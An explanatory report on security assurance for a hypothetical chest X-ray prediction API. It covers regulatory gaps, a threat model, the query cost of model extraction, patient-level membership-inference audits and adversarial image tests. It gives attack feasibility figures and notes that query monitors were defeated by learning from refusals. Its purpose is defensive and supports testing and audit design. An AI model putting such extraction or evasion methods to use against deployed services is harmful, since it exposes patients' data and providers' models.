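NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, is one of two voluntary documents that apply to AI systems in every industry. It describes attacks and defences but doesn't give companies a list of requirements. It treats query access as one of an attacker's basic capabilities and covers extraction, membership inference, the reconstruction of training data, adversarial examples and prompt injection. It also discusses limiting users' queries and detecting suspicious ones to defend against extraction, but warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these defences.

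ETSI, a European standards organisation that works mainly on telecommunications, gives more direct instructions in EN 304 223. The standard, which dates from early 2026, grew out of a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for developers and for the organisations that operate AI systems. Several concern API access:

- A developer that offers an API to outsiders must have controls against attacks made through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries.
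- Developers must check that a model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer its non-public features or its training data.
- Threat models should cover attacks specific to AI, including model inversion and membership inference.
- Operators must log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents.

The requirements are mandatory only for a company that wants to claim it meets the standard. They fit prediction APIs better than the FDA's draft does, because they deal directly with queries and outputs. But they don't set a maximum for the rate limit, and a limit like Amazon's default barely slows a face reconstruction attack.

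### The main gaps

The table sorts the attacks by the documents that name them.

| Attack | Named in binding law | Examples of other documents that name it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Only as part of "confidentiality attacks" in the AI Act | FDA draft, NIST's taxonomy |
| Membership inference | Only in a recital of the AI Act | CR515, EDPB Opinion, NIST's taxonomy, ETSI's standard |
| Model inversion | Only as part of "confidentiality attacks" in the AI Act | FDA draft, CR515, EDPB Opinion, ETSI's standard |
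| Adversarial examples | Article 15 of the AI Act | FDA draft, CR515, NIST's taxonomy |
| Prompt injection | None | FDA discussion paper, NIST's taxonomy |
| Rebuilding a face from match scores | None | BioAPI |

A law can cover an attack without naming it. A court or regulator could decide that a company failed to provide reasonable assurance of security under section 524B, or adequate security under the GDPR, because it ignored a well-known attack. General wording also stays current longer than a list of attacks. But a company that has to guess what a regulator will consider reasonable may do very little, particularly if no competitor does more.

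None of these laws or standards sets a maximum success rate for an attack, such as a limit on the share of patients whom membership inference exposes. A manufacturer can choose which attack to test, how many queries to allow and which statistic to use, so it can report whichever result looks best.

Reporting duties have a similar gap. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A valid query that reveals a patient was in a cancer dataset causes none of these. The GDPR requires organisations to report many personal data breaches, but only once they know about them.

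### Should the duties be stricter?

Patients and bank customers bear much of the harm from these attacks but don't choose the defences. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model benefits from detailed scores, while a person whose data trained the model may never learn that those scores exposed them. Competition therefore gives the provider little reason to protect that person. Voluntary advice has also worked poorly in face recognition, where commercial services still return precise match scores 25 years after BioAPI's warning.

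Stricter requirements could also delay useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could keep beneficial tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, and its comments address generative AI in general rather than security, but the point applies here. Nobody has documented an attack on a medical model's answers that harmed a patient, while late diagnoses regularly harm patients. Requiring every developer to use adversarial training or differential privacy could also make some diagnoses less accurate.

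Regulators also risk requiring a defence that doesn't work. Feng and colleagues broke four query-monitoring systems that had seemed almost perfect in earlier tests. If a law had required one of them, companies would have had to keep paying for it until legislators changed the law. The EU had a related problem with the AI Act, when it had to postpone deadlines it had set before the standards were ready.

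These objections are strong against rules that dictate a particular defence, but much weaker against duties to measure risks and withhold unnecessary information. Regulators could require a provider to report its privacy risk for the most exposed patients, keep logs of queries, and hide match scores from callers who don't need them. None of these measures would change a diagnosis, though logs would add some cost and create another store of sensitive data to protect. But logs would give regulators evidence they now lack about how often attacks happen, which would help them decide whether more expensive duties are worthwhile.

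## Testing a deployed model and arguing that it is secure

Regulators mostly let companies decide how to show that a model is secure. Safety engineers often present their evidence in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "no X-ray waits more than four hours for a radiologist". The evidence consists of test results, records and design documents. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions. Without the argument, a hospital may receive hundreds of pages of test results without knowing what they prove.

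### Why a low failure rate is not enough

A chest X-ray model that makes a dangerous mistake on only 10 of 10,000 ordinary X-rays could still fail on almost every image an attacker submits, because the attacker chooses the images.

Random testing can miss a model's weaknesses. If one in a million small alterations to an image changes the diagnosis, a tester who tries 10,000 random alterations has a 99% chance of finding none. An attacker who can follow the model's gradient may find one in a few steps.

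Backups are also less reliable against an attacker. If two models each miss 1% of cancers independently, both will miss the same cancer only once in 10,000 cases. But an altered image that fools one model often fools the other, so an attacker can make both fail at once.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers can't guarantee how a black-box system will behave from a finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions. A useful security claim therefore has to specify the attacker's access and resources.

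### A threat model for an X-ray service

A hypothetical company sells chest X-ray analysis to 300 clinics through an API. It trained its model on 150,000 X-rays from 60,000 patients at two hospitals. Each reply contains scores for ten findings, rounded to whole numbers, and a heat map. The company charges $1 per X-ray and limits each clinic to 500 a day. Radiologists read every X-ray, but clinics use the scores to decide which to read first.

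| Attacker | Access and resources | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company | A clinic's API key and its own unlabelled X-rays | Copy the model |
| Insurer | A customer's X-ray, a clinic's API key and a public model for comparison | Learn whether the customer's data trained the model |
| Dishonest clinic employee | Can alter images before upload and see the scores | Cause or prevent a treatment |
| Intruder | A software flaw or stolen password | Take the model or change its replies |

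The company makes three claims, one for each of the first three attackers. All three assume that the model's parameters stay secret and that nobody has tampered with the server. A complete case would need separate claims about the server, because an intruder who took the model file would undermine all three.

### What a copy would cost

The first claim is that an outsider would have to spend more than $100,000 to build a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of a fixed set of test X-rays. To test this claim, the company hires a team to attack the API with the best published methods and measure agreement as the number of queries rises. The team should try querying with X-rays from unrelated hospitals and with X-rays from the two hospitals that supplied the training data, since a rival might obtain either.

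Suppose the best attack reaches 90% agreement after 130,000 queries. The fees alone would be $130,000, so the result narrowly supports the claim. If someone published a method that needed 30% fewer queries, the fees would fall to $91,000 and the claim would be false. The company would also have to review its security case if it cut its price or returned more detailed scores.

The largest remaining risk is a stolen key, because the clinic rather than the attacker would pay the fees. At 500 queries a day per key, the attack would take 260 days with one stolen key and 26 days with ten. The company should therefore state the minimum time an attack would take as well as its minimum cost, and test how quickly it notices a stolen key.

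The argument that altered images can't harm patients shouldn't rely on the high cost of a 90% copy, because a rougher copy might be good enough for designing such images.

### The most exposed patient

The second claim is that no patient's membership-inference AUC exceeds 0.75. Knolle and colleagues recommend that audits report results for each person who contributed data, or for each record if nobody can link records to people. They warn that an average isn't enough, even when measured at a very low false alarm rate.

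The company can use their method, but the testers should round the models' scores as the API does, because the claim is about what a customer can see.

With 200 models, the estimate for a patient with a true AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If all 60,000 patients had one X-ray each and faced no risk, the highest estimate would be about 0.67 by chance. The company shouldn't treat the highest estimate as exact, or ignore a patient who scores just under the limit. It can train another set of models and estimate the AUCs of the highest-scoring patients again.

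These tests measure the risk from a training procedure, using models trained on half the patients. The deployed model may have been trained on all of them, so the company has to argue that the results also apply to that model. The tests also cover only the attacks that the team tried.

Differential privacy can provide stronger evidence. If δ is negligible, the highest possible AUC is

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

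To keep this below 0.75, the company needs an ε of less than about 1.1 for each patient, counting all of that patient's X-rays together. At an ε of 3, the limit is 0.95, so the guarantee alone wouldn't support the claim.

Even a patient within the limit faces some risk. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an attack with an AUC of 0.75 and a 1% false alarm rate would recognise that patient's X-ray about 8% of the time. The company should reopen the security case if it adds patients with a rare disease or switches to a larger model, because either change could expose more people.

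### Altered images and the second check

The third claim is that an altered image can't change a patient's treatment unless a second check also fails. It covers the clinic as well as the model, so testers have to trace every way a score can affect a patient.

One way an attack may succeed is that the radiologist trusts the model too much. Testers can add altered X-rays to a supervised trial and record how often radiologists accept the model's wrong answer. If they accept none of 300 wrong answers, the true rate for similar images is probably below 1%. The result doesn't cover other kinds of alteration, which an attacker would be free to use.

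The radiologist is also a weak check if they see the same altered file as the model. In the mammogram study described earlier, radiologists missed many forged images. The clinic could instead have the radiologist read the original from the X-ray machine's archive and have software check that the uploaded file matches it. An employee who could alter the archive would still defeat both checks.

An attacker can also harm patients by changing the order in which X-rays are read. Lowering the score for a collapsed lung can send the X-ray to the back of the queue, and the delay may harm the patient even if the radiologist reads it correctly. The company could require clinics to read every X-ray within four hours, then test whether they meet that limit on busy nights and weekends. Four hours may still be too long for some emergencies, so staff need a way to move a patient forward regardless of the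 score.

The company would have to reopen the case as soon as any clinic began sending patients home because of a low score.

### What AMLAS covers

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Developers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, according to *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025).

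AMLAS has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must help to meet.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the model, such as a minimum share of cancers found.
3. Collect data that suits those requirements, and justify any gaps.
4. Train the model and record the main decisions.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers haven't seen.
6. Install the model in the full system, test it there and monitor it in use.

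Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which the developers fill in with their own evidence. If a test fails, they may have to return to an earlier stage. In one of the guide's examples, a chest X-ray classifier must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, so the developers add copies of each training image rotated in one-degree steps.

The method suits much of the third claim. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record how closely an independent clinician checks a cancer-screening model, and to consider people's tendency to trust automated answers. They also ask those who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

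But AMLAS covers attacks only briefly. Its definition of robustness concerns natural variation, such as flooded roads or a faulty sensor. The guide mentions adversarial behaviour once, as a possible source of bad inputs that developers should record. Security requirements belong in the safety case only if they affect how safe the model's output is. The claims about copying and membership inference would therefore usually fall outside AMLAS, because a model can leak a patient's history and still diagnose everyone correctly.

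Hawkins and colleagues are also sceptical of proofs that small pixel changes can't alter a model's answer, because these proofs are little help in judging how well a camera works in rain. Limits on pixel changes are much more relevant when someone is editing image files, but a proof for one patient's X-ray still doesn't apply to another's.

### Dividing the work

The X-ray company can't support every claim alone, because it rents servers from a cloud provider and the clinics decide how to use the scores. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement for MITRE in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*. They reviewed the literature and interviewed device makers, hospitals, consultants and security vendors.

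Hospitals traditionally took responsibility for running a device once they had bought it. With a cloud service, the maker runs part of the device itself, and what it rents from a cloud provider determines how those two divide the work. A maker that rents basic computing infrastructure manages the operating system and everything above it, whereas with a ready-made platform the provider manages more of those layers. The table applies the basic-infrastructure arrangement to the X-ray service.

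| Party | Main duties | Evidence for the assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Buildings, physical servers, underlying network | Security reports, notice of changes, recovery times |
| X-ray company | Operating system, API, model, logs, updates | Attack tests, patient-level audit, list of software components |
| Clinic | API keys, staff accounts, original images, use of the scores | Access reviews, reading times, practice without the service |

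Contracts should record this division. Chase and colleagues suggest service agreements that cover security, availability and backups. They note that device makers can use the purchasing rules in ISO 13485, a quality standard for medical devices, as a framework for checking suppliers. These agreements and checks matter because, as they point out, cloud providers themselves aren't regulated in this role.

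A failure at one provider can affect many hospitals at once. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on cloud services run by Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, which affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. Each clinic that uses the X-ray service needs a way to keep reading images when the API is down. It could read them in order of arrival, with staff moving urgent patients forward.

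### Tests that match the service

A penetration test should cover the whole service, including the web server, the program that opens image files, the storage, the staff accounts and how clinics store their keys. A team that tests only the model could miss a flaw like the one in MONAI Label. Chase and colleagues warn that device makers may struggle to test cloud components managed by a provider, because they have to follow that provider's rules. The company should list the parts its testers couldn't attack and explain what other evidence it has that they are secure.

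Testers should also design attacks against the defences in use. If the service refuses images that resemble earlier ones, testers should try to learn from the refusals, as Feng and colleagues did. They should know how the defence works, since a real attacker may find out. For the altered-image tests, the company should give them the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues argue that such access helps testers find problems even in a model that customers can only query, partly because many black-box attacks are slower ways of estimating what testers could compute directly from the parameters.

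Automated tests won't find everything, so Chase and colleagues recommend adding manual red teaming, in which experts look for unusual behaviour and try to exploit it.

### Logs, updates and withdrawal

If a clinic reports a suspicious result, investigators will need logs showing who sent the image, when, which version of the model processed it and what it returned. A digital fingerprint of the file would let them check it against the clinic's original without the company storing another copy. But the fingerprint won't match a slightly altered version of the file, so the company may also need to keep some images for a limited time. The company should restrict who can read these logs.

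Chase and colleagues distinguish models that keep learning during use from locked models, which change only when the developer releases a new version. A model that keeps learning can change without an independent test and may learn from data an attacker supplies. The developer can run the same tests on every release of a locked model, although improvements take longer to reach patients.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, but the company may need to repeat more than that. Retraining on new patients could change the results for all three claims, while a new heat map could affect copying and privacy even if the diagnoses stay the same. Returning to an older version after a bad update can bring back an old weakness, so the company should keep each version's test results with that version.

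Eventually the company will have to retire the model. Chase and colleagues found that commonly used guides to the life cycle of AI systems barely cover this phase, and it didn't come up in their interviews. A withdrawal plan for the X-ray service should cover at least the following:

- how much notice clinics receive, and how they will order their reading without the scores;
- who can shut the service down immediately after an attack;
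- when the company cancels the API keys and closes the old address;
- which copies of the model, training data and logs it deletes, and which it must keep for investigations.

Deleting the model doesn't protect patients from someone who has already copied it or recorded its answers.

### How much access outside auditors need

A company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result. An outside auditor is more credible but could use its access to copy the model. Based on the figures above, the answers to 130,000 X-rays would be enough to build a close copy.

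*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model, because queries provide concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves, work with any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, may overlook rare failures, and often can't tell what caused a problem. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

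Both positions make sense for the X-ray service, because testing the three claims requires different kinds of access. Queries are a good way to test whether a rival could copy the model, since the rival would have only queries. The patient-level audit requires the training data and the training code. Testing altered images properly requires the model's parameters and a visit to a clinic.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors more access without handing over the model. Auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then send them to the company to run on the real model and data. They could also use an API that lets them run calculations on the model's parameters without downloading them. Such an API is hard to design because some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

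Auditors could also work on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both familiar from financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level that companies already accept from their own employees. That seems plausible for a large developer, but a small medical company may find a secure room and a long visit expensive.

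### An audit that reveals only differences

An audit can also limit what the auditor learns. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes such an audit for testing whether a model treats groups differently. In the X-ray service, an auditor might submit pairs of images, one from a man and one from a woman. The company would reply 1 if the model flagged only the man's, −1 if only the woman's, and 0 if it flagged both or neither.

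The average reply equals the difference between the two groups' rates. If the model flags 30% of men and 22% of women, the average is 0.08 no matter how the auditor pairs them. A reply of 1 or −1 reveals the model's answers for both people, but a reply of 0 doesn't reveal whether it flagged both or neither.

Ajarra and Basu study how hard it is to recover the model from such replies, assuming a finite list of candidate models and a finite list of permitted pairs. They prove that deciding whether a limited number of pairs could tell all the candidates apart is at least as hard as Minimum Test Cover, which resembles choosing the fewest medical tests that distinguish every disease on a list. Minimum Test Cover is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case of either problem efficiently.

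That is a worst-case result, and many individual cases may be easy. An attacker also doesn't need the smallest set of queries or an exact copy of the model. If the auditor could pair images freely, they could pair any man's image with a woman's image that they knew the model didn't flag, and so learn the model's answer for the man's image. Ajarra and Basu therefore fix the method of pairing before the audit begins, and the auditor chooses only which pairs to submit.

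A company could also falsify some replies to hide unfairness. The auditor can counter this by asking about many similar pairs and taking the most common answer, which works if the company falsifies fewer than half of the replies and similar pairs usually get the same true answer. In a test on criminal justice data, the error in the estimated difference rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the company could falsify each reply with 40% probability. The other main tests used credit and student records, and none used medical images.

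A diagnostic model may flag one group more often because that group has more disease. An auditor could learn more by pairing only men and women with confirmed pneumonia, because the average reply would then show whether the model misses the disease more often in one group.
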